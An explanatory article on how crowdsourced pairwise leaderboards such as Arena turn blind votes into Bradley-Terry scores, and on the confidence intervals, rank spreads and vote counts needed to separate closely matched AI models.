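# Statistical power and confidence intervals in crowdsourced pairwise comparisons of AI models

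## How votes become scores with error margins

Crowdsourced pairwise comparison ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor to a website asks a question, two language models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which models wrote them. Software then turns many of these votes into one score per model and sorts the scores into a leaderboard. The best-known leaderboard of this kind belongs to Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

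Every score on a crowdsourced leaderboard is an estimate. It would have been slightly different if other people had voted or the same people had asked other questions. A confidence interval measures that uncertainty. Statistical power is the chance that a given number of votes will reveal a real difference between models. Both matter most near the top of the leaderboard, where a few points separate models that compete for the same customers.

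### The vote

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Chatbot Arena*. They asked for comparisons instead of grades because strangers don't share a grading standard, and one person might give a seven out of ten to an answer that another would give a nine. The site suggests no prompts, so people ask whatever they like, in any language. If voters can't choose after the first pair of answers, they can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. If they still can't choose, they can click "tie" or "both are bad".

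The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and then draws a new pair, as described in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Users can also pick the two models themselves, but those votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some users try to get round the anonymity by asking a model its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the platform discards such votes, which made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025, and thins out heavily repeated prompts, which removed about another 10%.

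Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. These votes contain no ties because Arena leaves out cases where the user skips the vote. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena now estimates both biases along with the scores to separate them from model quality.

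The site's name has changed twice, which makes older papers confusing. LMSys, a research collective, launched it as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 (LMSys, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). In September 2024 the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and Arena dates its independence as LMArena from that month. Arena later dropped the "LM", saying it had outgrown the prefix. The encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* dates that announcement to 28 January 2026.

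### The scores

A simple ranking by share of votes won would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single number, its Bradley-Terry score, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

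P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give A a win probability of one half. The difference a − b is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, or log-odds. A difference of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, and 2.30 means 10 to 1.

The platform can't observe the scores directly, so it estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood. It starts with any guess at the scores and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded vote. It then adjusts the scores until the product of these probabilities is as large as possible. In the plain version of this fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model over all its battles equals the number it actually had. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one, because the formula gives that win a lower probability.

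A score such as 1527 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. Adding 100 to every score on the board leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the votes don't determine the overall level, and someone has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measured the rest from there.

Ties also need a rule, because the formula accepts only wins and losses. The common solution, which Arena's default board uses, is to count a tie as half a win for each side and to treat "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose that A wins 40 of 100 votes, B wins 30, and 30 are ties. Counting ties as half wins gives A 55 out of 100, or 55%. Dropping them gives A 40 out of 70, or 57.1%, which makes A's lead look larger. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) objects that the Elo system doesn't account for ties, though they make up a notable part of human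 judgments. Half wins are a convention and don't explain why people fail to choose, but they do little harm when ranking models close in strength, as the error calculations below show.

In its first months the platform did not fit all the votes at once. It used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and updated them vote by vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K is a fixed step size. With K at 4, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 2 points and the opponent loses 2. Each update partly overwrites what earlier votes contributed, so recent votes weigh more and the order of the votes affects the final ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration from the platform's notebook, in which replaying the same votes in reverse shifted the ratings substantially.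 Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but not for a released model with fixed weights. With a constant K, the ratings also keep fluctuating however many votes arrive.

In December 2023 the platform therefore switched to the Bradley-Terry fit. In its update that month, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSys promised "significantly more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals". Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, treat Bradley-Terry and Elo as the batch and online forms of the same kind of calculation. The platform kept the Elo scale for display, so people still speak of a model's "Arena Elo".

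### Reading a leaderboard

On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. Multiplying log-odds by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, converts them to points. A model rated d points above another has a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Gap in Arena points | Chance that the higher model wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
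| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Small gaps in score correspond to win chances only slightly above 50%. On the board of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, followed with 1520. The formula converts this seven-point gap into a 51.0% chance that the leader wins a blind comparison between the two. The tenth-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had 1501 points, which gives the leader a 53.7% chance against it.

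The default board counts a tie as half a vote for each model, so these percentages are shares of all votes, including ties. Arena also publishes a version without ties, where the gaps are wider. In mid-November, the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, was 249 points with ties and 356 without. Gaps from two boards can be compared directly only if both boards treat ties the same way.

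Scores also change over time. On 18 November, Arena (2026) listed the top two models 5 points apart and Gemini 4 Neon third with 1518. Four days and about 50,000 votes later, the gap between first and second was 7 points, and Neon had fallen to 1512. The models had presumably not changed. Random error would be expected to cause changes of this size in scores based on a few thousand votes, and we can calculate the size of that error by treating each vote as a coin toss.

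### The error in a score

If you flip a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads will rarely be exactly 50. The typical deviation from 50, called the standard error, is 5 heads. A 95% confidence interval for the coin's true chance of heads is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is roughly 10 percentage points here. The 95% means that if many people each flipped the coin 100 times and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

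We can also use the interval as a test, calling the coin biased whenever the interval excludes 50%. With 100 flips, that happens at 40 or fewer heads, or at 60 or more. A fair coin gives such a result about 6% of the time and is wrongly called biased, which is a false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects a bias that does exist. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the power is only about 18% with 100 flips but 89% with 1,000. If it lands heads 51.4% of the time, the equivalent of a 10-point gap on the leaderboard, even 1,000 flips give a power of only about 16%. A test that finds no bias may therefore have used too few flips to detect one.

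A model's battles resemble these flips. Take a model that has n decisive votes (votes that are not ties) against opponents of about its own strength, whose scores are already well known. The share of votes it wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which at p = ½ is 1/(2√n). The score, however, is in log-odds, and near one half the log-odds change four times as fast as the share does. Multiplying by four gives

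standard error of a score ≈ 2/√n in log-odds, or 347/√n in Arena points.

A thousand decisive votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of 11 points, and so an interval of about ±22. Ten thousand votes narrow the interval to ±7, and a hundred thousand to ±2. Halving the interval requires four times as many votes. Uneven matches give less precise scores. When a model beats its opponents ten times out of eleven, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large for the same number of votes.

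The formula is best treated as a lower limit on the error, since it gives somewhat smaller margins than Arena publishes. On the mid-November board without ties, Gemini 4 Carbon had 3,309 decisive votes and a published interval of ±13, compared with ±12 from the formula. Gemini 4 Argon had 15,792 decisive votes and a published interval of ±7, compared with ±5. Smaller margins are expected because the formula treats the opponents' scores as known and all the opponents as equals. Arena also gives extra weight to rarely seen pairings, which it says widens the intervals.

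The same arithmetic shows why counting ties as half wins is fairly harmless. About 23% of Carbon's 4,273 votes on Arena were ties. Including them narrows Carbon's interval from ±13 to ±10, but it also shrinks the gaps between models of similar strength in about the same proportion, so the board is hardly any better at telling those models apart.

The gap between two models' scores is subject to the errors in both. If those errors are roughly independent, the margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. On the board with ties, Carbon stood at 1526 ± 10 and Argon at 1522 ± 5, which makes the gap 4 ± 11 points. The data were therefore compatible with anything from Carbon leading by 15 points to Carbon trailing by 7. Arena shows this uncertainty as a rank spread, which it defines as the best and worst rank a model could have given all the confidence intervals.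 For both models, it ran from 1 to 3. Arena computes the intervals with the sandwich estimate, a variant of the formula above that stays valid when the Bradley-Terry model only approximates the way people vote.

People disagree about how far to trust these scores and their error margins. Some consider the published intervals sound because they come from well-tested statistical methods and contain the true scores about as often as they should. Others accept the intervals but argue that the leading models are too close for the available votes to separate. Critics of the platform's practices argue that the scores themselves are distorted, since developers can test several unreleased versions and publish only the best, and some models receive far more votes than others. A more radical objection is that voters want different things from a model, so no single ranking represents them all.

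## The view that the published intervals are sound

The platform's statisticians claim that their intervals should contain the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, the ones the platform would reach if voting went on forever, at about the stated rate. This doesn't require people to vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. When critics objected that the same model, entered twice, could get substantially different scores, Arena replied that such duplicates score within a reasonable confidence interval.

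### What the scores estimate

When the formula fits only roughly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair of models meets. Suppose X and Y have the same score, and model A wins 70% of its votes against X but 50% against Y. No single score for A reproduces both results. If nine in ten of A's votes are against X, A wins 68% overall, and the plain fit puts it 131 points above the other two. If the votes are split equally between X and Y, A wins 60% and leads by 70 points. A's score therefore depends partly on how the platform chooses opponents, which may change as votes come in.

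Chiang and colleagues remove this dependence by inverse weighting, which divides each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability that the platform showed that pair. Each vote on a pair shown nine times as often then counts one-ninth as much, so every pair has the same total influence and A leads by 70 points whatever the mix. In July 2025, Arena announced an improved version of the weighting, on the grounds that new models have few votes and withdrawn models can't collect any more.

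Weighting reduces precision. If A has 9,000 votes against X and 1,000 against Y, the 1,000 votes against Y determine half of its score. If all votes are about equally noisy, A's interval is 1.7 times as wide as it would be with 10,000 votes split evenly. Another 9,000 votes against X would narrow it by less than 3%.

### Bootstrap and sandwich

The bootstrap estimates the error in a model's score by resampling the recorded votes. In each round, the software randomly draws a new dataset of the same size, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the scores again. After many rounds, the spread of a model's refitted scores shows how much its original score could have varied. The method doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry probabilities being right, but every round requires a complete fit. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton describes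 cutting the platform's calculation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, partly by merging duplicate votes.

The sandwich estimate replaces the repetition with a formula. For one model whose opponents' scores are already known, and with all votes weighted equally, it is

variance of the score ≈ Σ(y − p)² / (Σp(1 − p))².

Here y is the result of a vote (1, 0 or ½), p is the predicted probability of a win, and the sums run over all the model's votes. The numerator measures how widely the results scattered around the predictions. The denominator depends on how strongly the predicted number of wins responds to a change in the score. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), and the expression simplifies to 1/Σp(1 − p). For n even matches that is 4/n, which gives the standard error of 2/√n derived earlier. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the numerator still measures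 the actual scatter. With many models the sums become matrices, and the scatter matrix sits between two copies of the other one, hence the name.

The estimate stays valid because the fit picks the scores at which the misses, y − p, add up to zero for each model. A sum of many independent misses is approximately normally distributed whatever probabilities produced them, and the sandwich formula requires only this. Chiang and colleagues rely on classic results by Peter Huber and Halbert White. Independence matters because the basic sandwich formula doesn't account for votes that influence one another or come from the same person.

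The formula also shows that ties between equally strong models narrow the interval. Such a tie has y = ½ and p = ½, so it adds nothing to the scatter but still counts in the denominator. If 23% of votes are ties, as they were for Gemini 4 Carbon, the interval is about 12% narrower than 2/√n would suggest when n includes the ties.

Chiang and colleagues compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals and found that they often looked identical. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, so the team chose them in 2024. Arena's live site kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, the general theory behind the sandwich method. Arena reported that the old and new intervals were in "very close parity".

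The company has since released *Arena-Rank*, which it describes in the announcement as the code behind every leaderboard on its site. In the documentation's sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07, with a variance of 10.85 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, the distance from the rating to either end of the interval. So these are ordinary 95% intervals, computed for each model separately. Arena had logged no further change of interval method by 26 October 2026. Its help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Arena Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026, last updated in March), calls the ± figure a confidence interval without giving a percentage, but the code's example sets the level at 95%.

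### Do the intervals contain the true scores?

Real votes can't show whether the intervals contain the true scores, because nobody knows those scores. Chiang and colleagues replayed 213,576 historical votes and checked whether intervals from smaller samples contained the scores fitted to the whole set. Both kinds of interval did every time. The researchers consider this test less meaningful than a simulation because the "true" scores came from the same votes. They also used intervals widened to cover all models at once.

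In the simulation, the team drew true scores at random, generated votes from them, computed the intervals and counted how many contained the true score. It ran 20 trials for each combination of sample size and number of models. Coverage centred on the nominal level regardless of the number of models. The intervals widened as models were added, as expected when more models share the same number of votes.

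The simulation is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but weaker evidence about real voting. It had only 20 trials. At 95% coverage, a given model's interval should miss once in 20 trials on average, and zero to three misses would be unsurprising. Pooling the models makes the average steadier, but a shortfall of a percentage point or two could still go unnoticed. The simulated scores also lay between 0 and 1 in log-odds, so no two models were more than 174 Arena points apart, while the real board spans a wider range. The most important limitation is that the simulated votes came from the Bradley-Terry model itself. The case for the intervals when voters depart from that model rests on Huber's and White's mathematics, which the simulation didn't test.

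### From scores to ranks

A model's rank depends on all the other scores as well as its own. If each of 427 intervals has a 95% chance of containing its true score, about 21 of them should miss. A ranking built from all the intervals can therefore be wrong somewhere even though each interval has its stated 95% coverage.

Chiang and colleagues define their approximate ranking with a simultaneous confidence set, which has a 95% chance of containing all the true scores at once. They rank each model by counting only the rivals whose lowest score in the set is above the model's highest. With 95% confidence, this method ranks no model below its true position.

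Chiang and colleagues build the set from the chi-square distribution, which yields an ellipsoid around the estimated scores. Reading each model's interval off that ellipsoid makes it about 4 times as wide as the ordinary interval with 50 models, roughly the number they had, and 11 times as wide with 427. Much of this widening is unnecessary, since the Bonferroni correction, which splits the 5% error allowance equally among the models, widens the intervals by a factor of only 1.7 with 50 models and 2.0 with 427. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their correction was conservative and published both corrected and uncorrected intervals. Arena-Rank's sample output uses the uncorrected version.

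In November 2025 LMArena introduced the rank spread, which it calculates from these individual intervals. A model's best rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of rivals whose upper end is above its lower end. Take three invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1510 ± 6 | 1504 to 1516 | 1 to 2 |
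| B | 1505 ± 4 | 1501 to 1509 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1497 ± 5 | 1492 to 1502 | 2 to 3 |

A's interval overlaps B's but lies entirely above C's, so A could rank first or second, and C could rank second or third. B's interval overlaps both of the others, so B could hold any rank.

Before November 2025 the board showed only the best rank, which would have been 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. That favored models with few votes. With fewer votes, C might have had an interval of ±10 instead of ±5. Its upper end would then have reached 1507, and C would have shared first place. LMArena gave this advantage as a reason for the change.

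Under the new rule, LMArena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are therefore tied, since both could be second, even though A's interval lies entirely above C's. The right basis for comparing two particular models is their scores and intervals, not whether their rank spreads overlap.

### Overlapping intervals and direct tests

Even the intervals are an imprecise way to compare two models. B leads C by 8 points. If their errors are independent, the margin on that gap is √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points, so B is better than C on a direct test. But their intervals overlap by a point, and the rank spread does not settle their order.

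The overlap rule is stricter than a direct test because it requires the gap to exceed the sum of the two margins, while a direct test requires only that the gap exceed the square root of the sum of their squares. With equal margins w, the thresholds are 2w and 1.41w, so the overlap rule requires a gap 1.41 times as large, or twice as many votes to separate the same two models. The ratio between the thresholds is smaller when one margin is much larger than the other. It was 1.34 for Gemini 4 Carbon at ±10 and Gemini 4 Argon at ±5 in mid-November.

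When two models are equally good, a direct test at the 5% level wrongly separates them 5% of the time, and the overlap rule does so only about 0.6% of the time. But the overlap rule has less power. If a true gap is large enough for the direct test to detect it 80% of the time, the overlap rule detects it only about half the time.

This strictness partly makes up for the lack of a correction for comparing many models. If ten equally good models had equal and independent errors, direct tests of all 45 pairs would wrongly separate at least one pair about 63% of the time, compared with about 15% for the overlap rule. Any given model's rank spread would cover the full range from 1 to 10 at least 95% of the time, which is roughly what a reader would hope for. This assurance weakens when more than ten models are nearly equal, as is the case on Arena. In mid-November, its ninth-ranked model had a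 rank spread from 4 to 20.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, propose a method that avoids the problem. They test each model against every rival, correct for the number of tests, and count how many rivals are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. These two counts give the model's best and worst possible rank. Their correction, Holm's procedure, reduces the number of tests it corrects for as it finds rivals that clearly differ from the model. With 20 close rivals left, a gap must exceed about 3.0 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.8 under the overlap rule when margins are equal. Arena's overlap rule is therefore nearly as strict as a formal correction at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

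Neuhof and Benjamini also tried the more obvious approach of bootstrapping the ranks themselves. In their simulations, those rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when all true scores differed, but only 66% of the time when some were equal. Their own method achieved 98% even with equal scores. Models with equal true scores share a range of ranks, and the bootstrap often misses part of that range because it starts from the order observed in the data. This doesn't count against the bootstrap intervals that the platform used until 2025, because those were for scores.

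### Theory and published widths

If the theory is right, the published widths should follow from the vote counts. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology news site, reproduced 13 rows of Arena's text board from early September. The table compares the widths in seven of those rows with the simple formula, 1.96 × 347/√n, first unadjusted and then adjusted for 23% ties, the share that Carbon had in November.

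| Model | Votes | Published | Simple formula | Allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 Max | 2,906 | ±11 | ±12.6 | ±11.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Max | 7,668 | ±7 | ±7.8 | ±6.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13,346 | ±6 | ±5.9 | ±5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27,189 | ±5 | ±4.1 | ±3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 60,103 | ±4 | ±2.8 | ±2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 72,099 | ±4 | ±2.5 | ±2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76,015 | ±3 | ±2.5 | ±2.2 |

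The allowance for ties brings the formula very close to the published figures for models with few votes, but models with many votes have wider intervals than it predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 High has about 25 times as many votes as Claude Fable 5.1 Max, so its interval should be a fifth as wide, but the published interval is more than a third as wide. The extra width looks like an additional error of about ±3 points that doesn't shrink as a model collects votes. Combining this error with the one from the tie-adjusted formula, as the square root of the sum of their squares, reproduces all 13 published widths to within a point.

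Rounding, ties and uneven matches can't account for how much wider the published intervals are than the simple formula gives. On the board that excludes ties, Arena gave a model with 64,350 decisive votes an interval of ±4, while the formula gives ±2.7. Rounding is too small to explain that gap, since a published ±4 means at least ±3.5. Ties can't explain it either, since that board has none, and they make intervals narrower anyway. Uneven matches have little effect, since opponents 100 points weaker would widen an interval by only 4%.

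Inverse weighting, which Arena says widens its intervals, is a better candidate. A model that has been on the leaderboard for months may have been compared with some opponents thousands of times and with others only rarely, and the rare pairings then limit the precision of its score, as they did for model A above. Errors in the opponents' scores also contribute, though they should partly cancel when a model has many opponents. Adjusting for answer style and for biases in battles that start from ordinary chats adds more quantities to estimate from the same votes.

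The choice of zero point could also affect the intervals. Chiang and colleagues fixed one model's score at zero, which leaves that model with no error and adds its uncertainty to every other model's. If the live board is also anchored to a single model, the other models' intervals all include a shared error.

We don't know which of these dominates, and the answer affects how to read the board. An error that two models share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them would be more certain than their intervals suggest. Imprecision from rare pairings mostly doesn't cancel. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the board, because it gives only a separate interval for each model. Someone with all the votes could find out by running Arena-Rank with each adjustment switched off in turn, but the public dataset in the package's example has only about 140,000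 votes.

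## The view that close comparisons lack enough votes

Even if every published interval is correct, the intervals may not show which of two leading models people prefer. In mid-November, for example, the data implied that the gap between the top two models could have been anywhere from −7 to +15 points. On this view, the gaps at the top of the board are so small that telling the models apart would take far more votes than the platform has. Whether that is right depends on how many votes it takes to detect a gap of a given size.

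### The vote count for a head-to-head test

Suppose models A and B are compared n times and every vote picks a winner. Let δ be the margin, the distance between A's true chance of winning and one half. A test with a 5% false positive rate detects a difference when A's share of the wins is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96/(2√n), from one half.

With a true margin of δ, the observed share scatters around ½ + δ. For 90% power, it must land beyond the test's threshold nine times out of ten, so the threshold has to lie 1.28 standard errors below ½ + δ. The margin must therefore cover both distances:

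δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), which gives n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

For gaps of up to about 50 Arena points, the number of votes needed to detect the gap is roughly 1.27 million divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. Accepting 80% power reduces that number by only a quarter.

If a share t of all votes are ties, the platform must collect n/(1 − t) votes to get n decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win for each model doesn't change this total.

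| True gap in points | Decisive votes | Total with 23% ties | Total with 35% ties | Total with 44% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 170 | 210 | 240 |
| 50 | 510 | 670 | 790 | 920 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 4,100 | 4,900 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 12,700 | 16,500 | 19,500 | 22,700 |
| 5 | 51,000 | 66,000 | 78,000 | 91,000 |

The gaps in the table count only decisive votes, those that pick a winner. Arena's default board also counts ties, which pull the scores closer together. If 23% of votes are ties, a 10-point gap on that board corresponds to about 13 points in the table, and detecting it takes about 9,800 votes in total.

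The right tie rate to assume is uncertain. In mid-November, ties made up 23 to 26% of votes for the top few models on Arena, but about a third for Llama 3 70B. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found tie rates of 30 to 40% in three public datasets from the platform. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a median of 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% among the closest pairs.

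The two papers also disagree about what causes ties. In Lee's data, ties become more common as models get closer in strength. Tang and colleagues found almost no such pattern in 106,000 battles, where ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth with the widest rating gaps. Ties depended more on the prompt. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts and found that ties occurred at about 1.4 times the corresponding baseline rate on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones. Lee's pairs are mostly lopsided, which may explain part of the disagreement. Measuring the tie rate on a study's own prompts would be better than borrowing either figure.

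### When two models meet only other models

On a board with hundreds of models, most of the evidence about A and B comes from battles against other models. Suppose A and B never meet, and each has n decisive votes against opponents of similar strength whose scores are well known. Each score then has a variance of 4/n in log-odds, so the gap between them has a variance of 8/n. With m head-to-head votes, the variance would be 4/m. The two estimates are equally precise when n = 2m, so each model needs twice as many votes as a head-to-head comparison would, and the total is four times as large. Detecting a 10-point gap this way takes about 25,400 decisive votes for each model, or about 51,000 altogether.

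Medical statisticians face the same problem when trials have tested two drugs only against a placebo. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, give the fourfold rule and extend it to unequal numbers. If A has n₁ observations against the common comparator and B has n₂, together they are worth

n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

direct observations. With 1,000 patients on one side and 10,000 on the other, the 11,000 patients count for only 909. The result can never exceed the smaller of the two numbers, so collecting more data on a model that already has plenty hardly helps.

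The formula shows that the board can't reliably separate new models with similar ratings. Arena (2026) lists a public model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Even if all those votes were decisive, two new models with 1,000 each would have the equivalent of 500 head-to-head votes. Their ratings would have to differ by about 50 points for the board to separate them with 90% power.

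### The top two models in November

On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on Arena's default board. If that is the true gap and 23% of votes are ties, it equals about 9 points among decisive votes. A head-to-head test would need about 15,000 decisive votes to detect it, or 20,000 votes including ties. If the two models were compared only with other models, each would need about 40,000 votes.

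A few days earlier, Carbon had 4,273 votes and Argon had 20,779. By Thorlund and Mills's formula, those are worth about 3,500 head-to-head votes. The published margins of ±10 and ±5 also indicate too few votes for a close comparison. They give the gap a standard error of 5.7 points, so a true 7-point lead would be statistically significant only about 23% of the time. Any significant result would also overstate that lead, because only an observed gap above 11 points would pass the test.

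At those vote counts, one extra vote for Carbon would improve the comparison as much as 24 extra votes for Argon. But more votes may not be enough, because detecting a 7-point gap with 90% power would require intervals of about ±3 for both models, and many models with 60,000 to 80,000 votes still had intervals of ±4. Two models with intervals of ±4 must be more than 9 points apart for a direct test to separate them with 90% power, unless much of their remaining error is shared.

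The shortage is worse on boards that cover a single category of prompts. On one such board, Arena gave the leader a score of 1564 ± 25 based on 605 votes and the runner-up 1545 ± 12. The 19-point gap between them was smaller than its margin of error of 28 points. On another Arena board, from December 2025, the top-ranked model had 179 votes and a rank spread from 1 to 38.

### Lee's information budget

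Lee makes the most detailed case that preference studies are too small. Lee starts with the information in a single vote, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which one vote shifts the log-likelihood in favor of the true margin over an even split. For a small margin δ, this is about 2δ² per vote. The sum over all votes is the study's information budget, K.

Lee shows that, for any test, the false-positive rate and the rate of missed differences must add up to at least ½e^(−K). Allowing 5% false positives and 10% missed differences therefore requires K to be at least 1.2. For a 10-point gap, this means that any test needs at least about 2,900 decisive votes. The standard test needs 12,700. Lee acknowledges that the theory justifies the dependence on 1/δ² but not the constant 2.63.

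The theory also allows the margin to vary from prompt to prompt. The budget adds up squared margins, so differences in either direction increase it, while a leaderboard measures overall preference. If A wins 60% of coding votes and B wins 60% of an equal number of writing votes, the budget grows with every vote, yet neither model is preferred overall. A large budget can therefore show that two models differ without showing which one should rank higher. Lee also proves that when the differences are spread evenly over prompts, no way of allocating judgments avoids the limit.

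### How common are close pairs?

Lee checked how often small margins occur in 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, where people judge answers to a fixed set of curated questions. The table gives the margins and the number of votes needed to detect each one with 90% power.

| | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
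|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| Median of pairs with margins up to 0.10 | 0.072 | 506 | 0.037 | 1,878 |

Most of these comparisons are easy, and half of the Arena pairs could have been settled with about 26 votes each. But six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 0.10, and Lee considers these too close to settle with a typical Arena budget, which the paper puts at up to 500 votes per pair. A pair with a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only 263 votes, although the introduction says that such margins imply at least 500. That figure is the requirement for the median pair in the group.

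Six pairs are too few to estimate the percentage precisely. If the 34 pairs were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. They aren't, and it is unclear whether the selection favors close pairs or pairs with a clear winner. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner attract more votes, but Chiang and colleagues say that the platform concentrated votes on models of similar performance.

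For today's leading models, 17.6% is much too low. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to 70 Arena points. On Arena's mid-November board without ties, the top 49 models were within 70 points of one another, so every pair among them would count as close by Lee's definition. The people most interested in the ranking are comparing models in this range, where Lee's argument applies.

### Do curated prompts make differences clearer?

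Lee advises anyone with a limited budget to use curated prompts, arguing that they produce larger margins, but the paper's table doesn't support this. MT-Bench has a smaller margin than Arena at the 10th percentile and at the median, and the two are nearly equal at the 25th. MT-Bench also has a larger share of close pairs, 20% against 17.6%. None of these differences means much with so few pairs. Lee's bootstrap intervals for the median margin are 0.216 to 0.371 for Arena and 0.181 to 0.403 for MT-Bench.

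Two other analyses suggest the opposite, but both have problems. In the first, Lee compares MT-Bench and Arena at equal numbers of votes per pair. With 50 votes, the median gap from an even split is 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But MT-Bench's median margin of 0.285 is only 4.9 standard errors with 50 votes, so this comparison is hard to reconcile with the table of margins.

For pairs of models that appear in both datasets, Lee also reports that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. But on Arena, almost every prompt occurs only once for a given pair. The "win rate" on a single prompt is therefore either 0 or 1, and its variance across prompts is p(1 − p), where p is the pair's overall win rate. This is the ordinary randomness of a yes-or-no vote. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, so Lee can separate that randomness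 from real differences between prompts. Lee is therefore comparing all of Arena's variation with only part of MT-Bench's. These data don't show that curated prompts make differences between models clearer, though they may well do so.

### Images and code

Lee finds close comparisons outside text chat as well. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human votes on generated images, each comparison covers two image models on one prompt, and 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) had margins of at most 0.10. These close comparisons needed a median of about 1,600 votes. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs that the models write, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were that close and needed a median of 1,364 votes.

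These percentages are rough because Lee includes comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, two equally good models would split them more unevenly than 6 to 4 about a third of the time and so fall outside the "close" group. A model with a true win rate of 70% would fall inside it about equally often. The code figures are also odd, because Lee says the data cover ten models, which can form only 45 different pairs. The results show that being able to run the code doesn't make preferences between models obvious, but they are weak evidence that close pairs are more common for code than for chat.

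### What pooling adds

Lee calculates the votes needed for each pair separately, but Arena fits its Bradley-Terry model to all battles together, so a battle between A and C also helps compare A with B. Arena points out that even battles against models not listed on the leaderboard make the listed scores more precise.

Pooling votes across all pairs can make comparisons much more precise. If k equally strong models play a balanced round robin, in which every pair meets equally often, pooling makes each comparison as precise as k/2 times as many direct votes would. In early 2024, the platform had about 50 models with an average of 8,000 votes each. With evenly drawn opponents, two given models would have met about 160 times. On their own, 160 decisive votes can reliably separate models about 90 points apart. With pooling, the comparison is as precise as one based on about 4,000 direct votes,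 which can reliably separate models about 18 points apart. Real boards gain less because of ties, uneven matches and uneven pairing, but a calculation based on 500 direct votes still greatly understates how precisely the platform can compare a pair.

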